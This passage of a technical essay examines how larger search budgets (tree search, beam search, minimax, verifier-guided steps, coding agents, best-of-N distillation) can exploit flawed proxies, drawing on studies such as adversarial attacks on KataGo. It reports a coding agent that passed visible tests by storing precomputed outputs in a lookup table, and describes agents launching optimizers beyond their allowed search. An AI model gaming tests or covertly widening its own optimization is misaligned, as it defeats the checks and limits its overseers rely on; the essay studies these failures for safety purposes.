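| 8,000 | 0% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 92% | over 99.9% |

The tree search is much safer than best-of-N up to about 8,000 simulations, but its protection ends abruptly. If the program always plays its most visited action, it switches from never choosing the trap to always choosing it. A developer who tested the program at 100, 1,000 and 8,000 simulations would never see it choose the trap, and couldn't tell from the results what happens at 20,000. With best-of-N, the risk rises gradually, so a developer is more likely to notice it in tests at small budgets.

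The tree search's advantage over best-of-N grows as the trap gets rarer. With this default value, the number of simulations before the search first tries the trap grows roughly with the inverse square of the trap's prior. If that prior were one in a million, the search would first try the trap after about 6.4 billion simulations, while best-of-N would have even odds of drawing it at least once after about 693,000 drafts.

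### How much depends on the default value

This advantage depends on a detail that a user of the program might never think about. The table shows what happens to the original trap, with a prior of 0.001, when only its default value changes:

| Default value compared with the safe action | Search first tries the trap | Trap has most visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 lower | N ≈ 8,280 | N ≈ 16,560 |
| Equal | N ≈ 1,000 | N ≈ 2,000 |
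| 0.1 higher | N ≈ 120 | N ≈ 620 |

Grill and colleagues describe a version of the search that gives untried actions a pessimistic default value, the lowest found anywhere in the tree. The version that Frankston and Howard describe starts every action at zero, midway between a win and a loss. If the program is losing, this makes untried actions look better than those it has already tried.

Giving untried actions a default value of zero can remove the prior's protection altogether. Suppose the safe action has a value of −0.5 and the other action has a prior of one in a billion. The search tries the rare action after about four simulations. If it stops at ten simulations and picks an action in proportion to visits, it chooses the rare one 10% of the time. Best-of-10 would choose it at most once in 100 million decisions. So this kind of tree search lacks best-of-N's cap of N on the density ratio,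 and a small budget alone doesn't keep it close to the prior.

Improvements to the algorithm can also shorten the delay. Grill and colleagues proposed choosing actions from the exact solution y instead of the visit shares, partly because visit counts are slow to reflect a promising discovery. They tested this and two related changes in MuZero, a version of AlphaZero that plans with a learned model of its environment. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the modified program did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move and about equally well with 24 or more. But the delay was useful in the trap example, because a program that acts on the exact solution would raise the trap's probability from about 0.01% to 86% after the first simulation that reaches it.

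Faster search has a similar effect. Frankston and Howard, who aimed only to make training and play faster, distribute simulations according to the prior, which lets a graphics processor evaluate many positions at once. On one computer, the standard algorithm took 13 milliseconds to run 32 simulations from a single position in the board game Othello, while their algorithm ran 2,048 in 14 milliseconds. These simulations are less well targeted, but with that many, their method would be certain to try an action with a prior of 0.001 at least twice. In the trap example, it would then give the trap about 72% of the probability. Engineers who set a safe search budget in time or money could therefore exceed the safe number of simulations just by installing faster software.

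### Convergence to the proxy's optimum

In theorems about tree search, more simulations usually count as an improvement. *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, an earlier search rule with an exploration bonus but no learned prior. The paper proved that UCT is consistent in decision problems that have a fixed length or discount later rewards, meaning that its choices approach the optimal ones with enough simulations.

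"Optimal" here refers to the rewards that the simulations return. If those rewards come from a flawed proxy, the theorem implies that the search will eventually find the action the proxy rates highest, even if that rating is a mistake. The theorem covers UCT rather than AlphaZero's rule, but AlphaZero's λ_N also approaches zero, so the prior loses its influence there too.

Whether this is dangerous depends on where the proxy's errors are. In Go, the value network only estimates results that the search has not reached. The rules determine who has won at the end of a game, so a deep enough search replaces the network's estimates with true results, and an unlimited search would correct every error.

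The mail assistant has no such final result. If it used a tree search to build replies sentence by sentence, the scoring program would also rate the finished reply. More simulations would correct bad guesses about which opening sentence leads to a high rating, but they would not correct the high rating the program gives a false refund. MuZero falls between AlphaZero and the mail assistant because its search runs inside a learned model, and an error in that model can remain however deep the search goes.

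Board games therefore provide evidence mainly about errors that search can correct in principle. They provide much weaker evidence about a system whose final goal is mistaken.

### How long convergence can take

Even when search can correct an error, it may take far too long. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, showed this with a simple problem in which the program can stop or continue at every step. If the longest path has ten steps, stopping immediately earns a reward of 0.9, stopping after one step earns 0.8, and so on down to 0. Continuing all ten times earns the highest reward, 1.

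There are only 11 possible endings, so trying each once would find the best. But the rewards UCT finds fall as it goes deeper, so it keeps returning to the early exits. Coquelin and Munos proved that the number of simulations before UCT first finds the best ending can grow at least double-exponentially with the path's length, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. After this phase, UCT almost always follows the best path.

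Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proofs and showed that AlphaZero's search also has a double-exponential lower bound. They note that the bound would not apply to a program that never visits the same ending twice. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024), which tests a different algorithm on the same problem, also warns that such examples don't show which method is better in general, particularly when an opponent or chance is involved.

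This result can help or hurt safety. If the reward at the end of the path is an error in the proxy, the search may never find it with any practical amount of compute. But the search may also never find evidence at the end of the path that an attractive early move is a blunder.

### What more search did for a Go program

The best evidence about value-network errors comes from attacks on KataGo, a Go program that uses an AlphaZero-style search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Through most of such a game, KataGo's value network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

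More search helped KataGo, but slowly:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo already plays much better than the best humans. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move, even on fast consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also cite an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a copy of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 simulations.

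A different error disappeared with much less search. An earlier adversary beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Without search, KataGo's network was over 99.5% confident of winning after its last move in these games, but it won about 1% of them. With 8 simulations, it lost only 15% of games to this adversary's standard version, and with 32 or more the attack stopped working. The mistake showed up one move later, so even a shallow search could find it.

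### Did search correct the errors or avoid them?

A lower loss rate doesn't prove that search corrected the value network. KataGo might have formed fewer rings when it searched more. The adversary also planned as if KataGo played without search, so its predictions of KataGo's moves became less accurate as KataGo's search budget grew.

To separate these explanations, an expert Go player on the team chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations. Each was the last point at which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave it more simulations and checked whether it ranked a winning move first:

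| Simulations | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search corrected errors in these positions, but progress was not entirely steady. In one position, KataGo found a winning move with 50,000 simulations, preferred an inconclusive one with 100,000, and chose a winning move again with 250,000.

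These games came from an adversary that had trained against at most 256 simulations. The final version had trained against up to 131,072, and its traps were harder to detect. In a sample of 25 games from each version, the average number of moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

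It is hard to treat any fixed number of simulations as safe, because the number that corrects today's known errors may not be enough against an opponent that has trained against it. Each additional move of depth can also make the tree many times larger, so it may be easier for the attacker to hide a trap deeper than for the defender to find it.

### Signs that search can exploit an error

None of these results show KataGo getting worse as it searches more, but the adversary may have got worse with more search of its own. Against KataGo with 4,096 simulations, the adversary did best with 128 to 600. More simulations did not help and may have reduced its win rate.

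Overoptimization could explain this, since the adversary's search relied on a faulty model of its opponent. A more accurate model did help in some cases. Wang and colleagues examined five games in which the adversary had reached a winning position against KataGo using a million simulations and then made a mistake. When the adversary's search also simulated KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, although its own budget stayed at 600. In two of them, modeling KataGo with ten simulations was enough. However, they suggest a simpler reason that a larger budget didn't help, namely that the adversary's strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. They played only about 150 games per setting, so the decline might also be chance.

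Researchers have constructed game trees in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, an effect called minimax pathology. The attacks on KataGo instead show a program that improves with more search but remains far from reliable.

### Later defenses

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the improved versions and two other defenses. In one, they trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

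| Program under attack | Its simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defense, adversary from the same training process | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of defense, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
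| Same program and adversary type, after further training | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The benefit of search varied greatly between attacks. With 4,096 simulations, the program with nine rounds of defense was fairly safe against one adversary, but it lost 42% of games against another even with sixteen times as many. A developer who tested only the first attack would have concluded that moderate search solved the problem.

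These results also undermine the premise that the base policy is rarely harmful. KataGo's prior plays very well in ordinary games, but without search KataGo lost every test game against the ring attack. An opponent can steer a game towards positions where the prior fails, so failure rates from ordinary games are a poor guide to the risk. Weaker search was more dangerous here because it left errors that deeper search could sometimes correct.

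More search did increase the computing needed for an attack. When Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the program with nine rounds of defense, it won over 60% of games against 256 simulations after 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Reaching a similar result against 1,024 simulations took slightly more than four times as much computing, mainly because the training games required more computing to play. For this attack, the attacker's computing therefore grew roughly in proportion to the defender's. But the attacker only has to train once, while the defender has to run the additional search on every move.

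## Beam search and game trees: two older cases where more search did worse

More search made KataGo stronger, but it led to worse results in two cases from outside AI safety, machine translation and early research on game-playing programs. In both, a small search budget had hidden a flaw.

### How beam search works

A neural translation model builds a sentence one word at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every possible next word and to a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these step probabilities. Beam search looks for a translation with a high probability:

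1. Start with an empty sentence.
2. Extend every unfinished sentence on the list by every possible next word.
3. Keep the k most probable results, finished or unfinished, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the most probable sentence on the list is finished, then return it.

The beam width k is the search budget. With k = 1, called greedy search, the program takes the most probable word at each step. The model's probability is the proxy score, so the same network proposes and ranks the candidates.

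A small k doesn't keep beam search close to its base policy the way a small N does for best-of-N. Suppose a good translation takes 20 steps and the model gives each step a probability of 75%, so the whole translation has a probability of 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Greedy search, which is beam search with k = 1, returns that translation every time, so the density ratio is about 315. Any protection a narrow beam gives against bad outputs therefore comes from its failure to find them.

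### Wider beams, shorter translations

In older statistical translation systems, wider beams usually gave better translations. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested neural systems on eight language pairs, using BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. In almost all cases, quality fell once the beam passed an optimal width, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. The main cause was that wider beams produced shorter translations. Adjusting the scores for sentence length moved most of the optimal widths to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell beyond them. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the effect its name.

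Short translations have an advantage because every extra word lowers the product. Suppose the model in the example above gives the end marker a probability of 1% at the first step. The empty translation then has a probability of 1%, about three times that of the good one. A beam of five drops it immediately if at least five first words are more likely. If it stays on the list, it becomes more likely than the good translation at the 17th step, when the good translation's probability falls below 1%. A beam of 100 can never drop it, because at most 100 candidates can each have a probability of 1% or more.

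Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often models really prefer the empty translation. They wrote a search that always finds the model's most probable output. It abandons a partial sentence as soon as its probability falls below that of the best finished one, which is safe because adding words can only lower the probability. On 2,169 English sentences to translate into German, the results were:

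| Search | BLEU | Missed the model's top choice | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the translation model's most probable output was an empty translation. Beam search gave good translations because it usually missed that output. Even a beam of 100 missed the most probable output for 53.6% of sentences, so in those cases that output's probability must have been below 1%.

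A larger, better model reduced the problem but did not remove it. It scored 31.7 BLEU with beam search, yet its top choice was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. The smaller model's top choice was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 word pieces.

Banning very short translations didn't fix the model's preference for short outputs. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were only slightly longer than that minimum. But when they fixed the length at whatever a beam of 10 had produced, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 on about half of the test set. When they instead adjusted the model's scores for length, exact search achieved 36.4 and a beam of 10 achieved 36.3. So most of the damage came from the preference for short outputs, and without it, exact search did about as well as the weaker beam search.

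Wider beams can find other bad outputs. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Auli and colleagues studied translations that merely copy the source sentence, which the model can learn to do from faulty training examples. The first copied word is improbable, so a narrow beam tends to drop it before the search reaches the rest of the copy. On an English–French test, copies rose from 2.6% of outputs with a beam of 1 to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

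### The penalty hidden in beam search

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, argued that beam search adds a useful bias of its own. They showed that it is equivalent to an exact search for a different goal. For greedy search, the goal is to maximize:

log probability of the translation − λ × R

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so improbable words have high surprisal. R is the sum, over all steps, of (surprisal of the chosen word − lowest surprisal available)². It is zero if every word is the most probable one at its step, and a single very improbable choice makes it large. As λ grows without limit, the best translation under this goal becomes the one greedy search finds. Meister and colleagues proved a similar result for wider beams, with a penalty on the whole list of k sentences.

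In the example, the good translation has a log probability of −5.75 and R = 0. The empty one has a higher log probability, −4.61, but its only step is 75 times less probable than the best alternative, which gives R = (ln 75)², or about 18.6. The good translation therefore scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.06.

This penalty can also be written into the score directly, so that it no longer depends on a narrow beam. Meister and colleagues tested several such penalties on 1,000 sentences:

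| Beam width | BLEU, no penalty | BLEU, best result with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.42 | 36.92 |
| 10 | 36.30 | 36.65 |
| 100 | 32.83 | 36.48 |
| 500 | 14.66 | 36.35 |

The explicit penalty almost eliminated the decline. By contrast, the bias from a narrow beam weakens as the beam widens, much as the prior's influence weakens in AlphaZero's tree search.

The reason the bias helps is less certain. Meister and colleagues link it to a cognitive science theory that people prefer sentences with evenly spread information. In their experiments, translations with more even surprisal scored higher, but the penalties that measured evenness most directly performed worst. The researchers suggest this is because those penalties don't also discourage high surprisal, so avoiding very improbable words may matter more than evenness. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text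 Generation* (2023) still describes the link as a hypothesis.

### How minimax can multiply errors

The second case goes back to around 1980. Chess programs of that time used minimax, which assumes that both players choose their best moves. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates the value of each resulting position with an evaluation function. It then works backwards, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's.

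Searching deeper can make a game-playing program's decisions worse. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved this for an infinite class of game trees, though most researchers had believed that looking further ahead always improved decisions. On these trees, unless the search reaches the end of the game, decisions become more random as the search gets deeper, because winning and losing moves increasingly receive the same minimax value and the program has to guess between them.

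To see how the errors build up, suppose a random game tree has two moves at every position, and about 62% of positions at every level are won for the player to move. The evaluation function labels each position as won or lost for that player, and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position.

Now let the program judge a position by looking one move further:

- In a lost position, both moves give the opponent a win. The program recognizes the loss only if it judges both resulting positions correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The error rate for lost positions therefore rises from 10% to 19%.
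- In a won position with one winning move, the program makes an error if it misjudges the winning move and correctly rejects the other. This happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. If both moves win, it has to misjudge both, which happens 1% of the time. On average, the error rate for won positions falls to about 7%.

When the program has to choose between a winning and a losing move, and guesses if they look equal, its chance of error is the average of these two rates. It has risen from 10% to 13%. Repeating the calculation gives:

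| Search depth | Chance of choosing the losing move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 7 | 25% |
| 11 | 37% |

*Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) describes a model of this kind in which the chance of error approaches 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

### Why chess mostly escapes

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) compares two simple games to find out why deeper search helps in chess. In Pearl's game, each square of a board contains a random 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half. Whoever makes the last move wins if the remaining square contains a 1. The evaluation function counts the 1s on the board.

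The second game has the same moves, but Nau changed how the board is filled. Each possible move adds or subtracts one point, and a square contains a 1 if the moves leading to it have a positive total. Positions that share most of their earlier moves therefore tend to be similarly strong. With 14 moves left, the program chose correctly between a winning and a losing move this often:

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Game with related positions |
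|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, searching to just under depth 13 is no better than guessing, even though the evaluation function becomes much more accurate as the game goes on. With three moves left, the function picks the right move 95% of the time without any deeper search. At depth 13, the search gets close enough to the end of the game to determine the winner.

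Nau suggested that chess is more like the second game, since a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. An isolated error matters less there because most of the positions around it point to the same conclusion. Pearl thought early endings were more important, because a blunder that quickly loses the game gives the search a reliable result. An experiment in Abramson (2013), *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, which dates from 1985, supports this idea. Deeper search made decisions worse when the program could recognize wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could do so at various depths. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, argued that deeper search helps if it reaches positions where errors are less likely.

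These explanations can all be partly right, and the effect does sometimes occur in real games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found that looking further ahead made decisions worse in some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle). They concluded that the effect is more common than researchers had thought. But it remains an exception in chess as a whole, where deeper search was a major reason for the success of IBM's Deep Blue.

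### The same effect in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether UCT, the search rule without a learned prior, can also get worse with more simulations. They invented games in which every winning position has at least one move that keeps the win. They could set the "critical rate", the chance that any other move throws the win away. At a rate of 1, every winning position has exactly one winning move.

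The experiments used 500 generated games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions under every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the program explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

The problem can arise even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. UCT judges a move by the average value of the positions it has examined after that move. If each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1, the share of won positions is 100 percentage points higher immediately after the good move than after the bad one. This difference halves with each additional move, so ten moves later it is only about 0.1 points. A search that explores all branches evenly examines mostly deep positions, so its averages for the two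 moves become almost equal. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved this for extremely high levels of exploration, but in their experiments decisions also got worse at much lower levels.

It is unclear how often this affects real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used a strong chess program to judge positions, and estimated that 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. However, they didn't show that UCT plays chess worse with more simulations, and they left the question of real applications open. They recommend that users plot performance against the number of simulations before relying on the algorithm.

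### A bad goal or a bad estimate

In translation, weak search helped because the model's highest-scoring output was often bad. Perfect search always found that output, so it did worst of all, and more computing power would make the translations worse until someone changed the score. In Pearl's game, as in Go, deeper search hurts only until the search is complete and true results replace the estimates, so enough computing power would solve the game.

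The two failures also carry different risks. A minimax search that has become random chooses a rare harmful action only as often as expected by chance, but a search that maximizes a flawed score can choose such an action every time, as exact search does with empty translations.

The translation researchers could see the problem because their BLEU scores, which compare output with human translations, fell sharply as the beam widened. The shop with the mail assistant has only its customers' ratings, which would not reveal the false refunds.

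## Reasoning models and coding agents: step-by-step search, delegation and retraining

Systems that solve mathematics problems or write software often select among partial answers, much as beam search compares partial sentences. The number of samples is therefore a poor measure of how far their outputs have moved from the base policy. These systems can select at every step of an answer or run a program that performs a much larger search, and their results can become training data for the next base policy.

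### Selecting at every step

Suppose a language model solves a mathematics problem in 20 steps. At each step it drafts four continuations, a verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best one. Each selection can make a continuation at most four times as likely as it was under the model alone. These limits multiply, as they do for a robot's successive actions, so after drafting only 80 single-step continuations, the system can make a whole answer up to 4^20 (about 1.1 trillion) times as likely. Choosing the best of 80 whole answers can make an answer at most 80 times as likely, even though it generates 20 times as much text.

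The trillion is a worst case that no important output will reach. To come near it, every step of an answer must be so unlikely that the answer remains extremely rare even after the search. But much smaller ratios can still do a lot of damage. Suppose a wrong answer has steps that each seem plausible, and the verifier ranks it first every time:

| Probability of each step | Whole answer, one draw | Best-of-4 at each of 20 steps | Best-of-80 on whole answers |
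|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 85% | 6% |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 27% | 0.008% |
| 30% | 1 in 29 billion | 0.4% | 1 in 360 million |

In the middle row, step-by-step selection makes the answer about 290,000 times as likely.

The multiplication matters most when a bad answer requires many separate bad choices. If the harm lies in a single step, such as one false claim, and earlier steps don't affect how likely that step is, selection makes the whole answer at most four times as likely to contain it.

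The same thing happens to the KL divergence. Each best-of-4 selection can add up to 0.64 nats, so 20 steps can reach 12.7 nats. Best-of-N would need about 900,000 whole answers to get that far. LawrenceC thought nobody would ever draw the 10 trillion samples needed to move 30 nats, but selecting the best of four at each step can move that far in 48 steps, using 192 short continuations.

### Verifiers for mathematics

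A large search can turn up wrong solutions that a mathematics verifier scores highly. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to judge finished solutions to school problems (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Accuracy rose until they drew about 400 solutions per problem, and then it fell. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared best-of-N with a beam search that used a verifier's score for each step. The beam search did better at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-N. On easy questions it got worse with more search, and some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing.

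Both experiments used models that are now old, and verifiers have improved. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models check difficult mathematics step by step. Longer reasoning raised the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 61 to 75 on balanced F1, which combines performance on correct and incorrect steps. Drawing several verdicts and choosing the best one hardly helped. The verifiers also found mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to catch than those of other models, so a verifier that catches one model's errors may miss another's. A search budget that is safe for one pairing of model and verifier may therefore be unsafe for another.

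### Drawing programs until one passes the tests

For software, the verifier is often a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied a system that generates programs until one passes. They used two collections of short programming tasks with incomplete tests, then checked the accepted programs against much larger sets of tests. One accepted program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list, but it converted every number to an integer. The original tests missed this error because they contained only integers.

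Unlike best-of-N, this kind of search doesn't rank the programs that pass. However many drafts it needs, it returns a random draw from all the programs that could pass. It is in effect a quantilizer whose q is the share of drafts that pass. If 5% pass, no program can become more than 20 times as likely as it is in a single draft, even with unlimited drafts.

But the tests limit how accurate the search can be. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, searching can't raise its accuracy on that task above 80%, and a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will always be more accurate. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more false positives, programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

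Across many tasks, the share of false positives still rises with the number of attempts, because the system solves easy tasks quickly and spends its later attempts on hard ones. An invented example shows the effect. Half of the tasks are easy, and half of the model's attempts at them are correct. The other tasks are hard, and 1% of attempts are correct while 4% are wrong but pass. A correct program is worth 1 point, and a wrong one that passes costs 4:

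| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a correct program | Tasks with a false positive | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 2% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 38% | 4% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 51% | 9% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 54% | 16% | −0.10 |
| 50 | 59% | 37% | −0.88 |

Stroebl and colleagues found that, on real tasks with the same cost-benefit ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. When the cost was high enough, making no attempts was best. They don't know what a hidden bug costs in practice, and for some models false positives grew much more slowly. Their models date from 2024 or earlier.

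### Agents that revise their own code

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the results. When a test fails, it usually uses the error message to change its program instead of starting again. Its tenth attempt therefore depends on the earlier ones, and may contain something it would almost never have written on the first. Choosing among ten independent draws from the base policy can make an output at most 10 times as likely, but that cap doesn't apply to these attempts.

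The total number of samples is also a poor description of a search, since the same budget can be used in very different ways. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three strategies that improve programs over many rounds, on five optimization tasks. The best way to divide a fixed budget between new starts and further rounds changed with the strategy, the task and the size of the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one start was the best with 40. They measured scores rather than safety.

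*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how such searches affect software quality. Coding agents were given 30 large tasks, from a 1,500-line program that reads data files to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features as real users would. A program that met the specification would pass both sets, so the researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

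Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap remained throughout the search and grew at later steps in several settings. Among the worst tenth of runs, it often grew as the search went on.

In one run, the search chose a worse program because it had a better score. The task was to write a C compiler. An early attempt produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The search selected this version, which only looked up answers in the table and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

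However, the gap measures more than cheating. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures came from features that worked separately but not together, as can happen in any unfinished program. A growing gap also doesn't prove that quality fell. If the visible pass rate rises from 50% to 95% and the hidden one from 40% to 60%, the gap grows even though the program has improved. So the average gap is not a clear case of overoptimization, though the compiler is.

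Better tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database task but rose by 25 points for the C compiler.

### When an action starts a larger search

An agent can also run an optimizer as one of its actions. If the email shop asks a coding agent to improve customer ratings, the agent could write a better reply, or it could write a short script that tries 100,000 replies on the scoring program and keeps the one that scores highest. Writing the script takes one sample from the agent's base policy, but the script runs a far larger search than the shop allowed.

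Arbital considers this loophole the key unsolved part of mild optimization. An agent that looks only for a good enough solution that takes little effort may build a maximizer, because doing so can meet both criteria.

A simple ban on delegation would be hard to write, since even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target. Arbital suggests instead counting the optimizing power of everything an agent sets in motion as part of the agent's own.

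Quantilizers offer a partial answer. According to Arbital's entry, their most important feature is that they are less likely than a satisficer to build a more powerful optimizer. A quantilizer can multiply the base policy's probability of an action by at most 1/q, so if the base policy starts a dangerous optimizer in one in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so in at most one in 10,000.

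This reply works only if the base policy rarely starts optimizers, which is unrealistic for a coding agent. Programmers often run optimizers to tune settings, compare designs or train models. If the base policy runs an optimizer in 20% of tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could run one in every task and stay within its limit of ten times the base policy's rate.

Most of these optimizers are harmless, and the harm bound covers the consequences of an action as well as the action itself. But those consequences depend on the computer. A ten-line program that tries 1,000 replies today may try a million on faster hardware. Its expected harm then grows, while its probability under the base policy stays the same. A safety test of the base policy on last year's computers could therefore be out of date even if nobody has changed the model or the value of q.

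Some systems normally delegate search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, to 67 mathematical problems. The agent keeps a collection of programs, and a language model repeatedly writes new versions of the better ones. At first the programs constructed mathematical objects directly. In the mode the researchers used most, each program instead searches for objects within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds.

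A single call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of candidates, and a thousand calls can cover billions. Each new program also searches for an improvement on the best object found so far, so the searches build on one another. In one comparison, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one.

AlphaEvolve can do this much search fairly safely because a program can often calculate exactly how good a mathematical object is. Even so, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the choice of verifier strongly affects the results. Searching this much against the email shop's scoring program would be much riskier.

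### Training on the winners

Developers can also train a model on the results of a search. In best-of-N distillation, they draw N outputs for each prompt, keep the best one, and train the model to produce outputs like it. The trained model can then give the result of best-of-N with a single draw, so using it takes much less compute.

If the developers repeat this with the same proxy, the limits multiply. One round of best-of-64 can make an output up to 64 times as likely as before, and four rounds can make it up to 64^4, or about 17 million, times as likely. The best of 64 outputs that were each already the best of 64 is the best of 4,096, so two rounds with perfect imitation are the same as best-of-4,096 on the original model. Four rounds are the same as best-of-17-million, but the developers draw only 256 samples per prompt in total, 64 in each round.

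We can follow the one-in-a-million harmful reply that the proxy ranks first:

| Rounds of best-of-64 | Equivalent N | Probability of the harmful reply in one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 64 | 0.006% |
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 262,144 | 23% |
| 4 | 16,777,216 | nearly 100% |

Real training is less exact. If the harmful reply never appears among the samples in the first rounds, the model may not learn it. But a model that learns from other exploits may generalize to new ones, and then no multiple of 64 limits how much more likely the new ones become.

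AlphaZero uses such a loop by design. It plays against itself, choosing moves by tree search. Developers then train the network so that its prior predicts how the search divided its visits and its value predicts who won. The next search starts from the improved prior. This saves much computing, but it removes the delay that a low prior provides. In the earlier example of a trap with a prior of 0.001, the search first tried the trap after about 8,280 simulations and had given it 17% of the visits by 10,000. If training copies this share into the prior, the next search tries the trap after about six simulations. In Go, training on the results of finished games would help correct the value network.

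The usual counterweight is a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Developers train the model to maximize:

average proxy score − β × KL[new policy, original policy]

The best solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was originally, however long training lasts. With β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, so the one-in-a-million reply would reach a probability of at most about 2%.

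This works only if the penalty always measures distance from the original policy. If each round instead measures distance from the previous round's policy, the exponents add up, and after four rounds the limit is exp(4/β). With β = 0.24, the limit on the ratio is about 64 after one round and about 17 million after four. The limit also applies only to the ideal solution, which real training approximates.

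### How training changes current models

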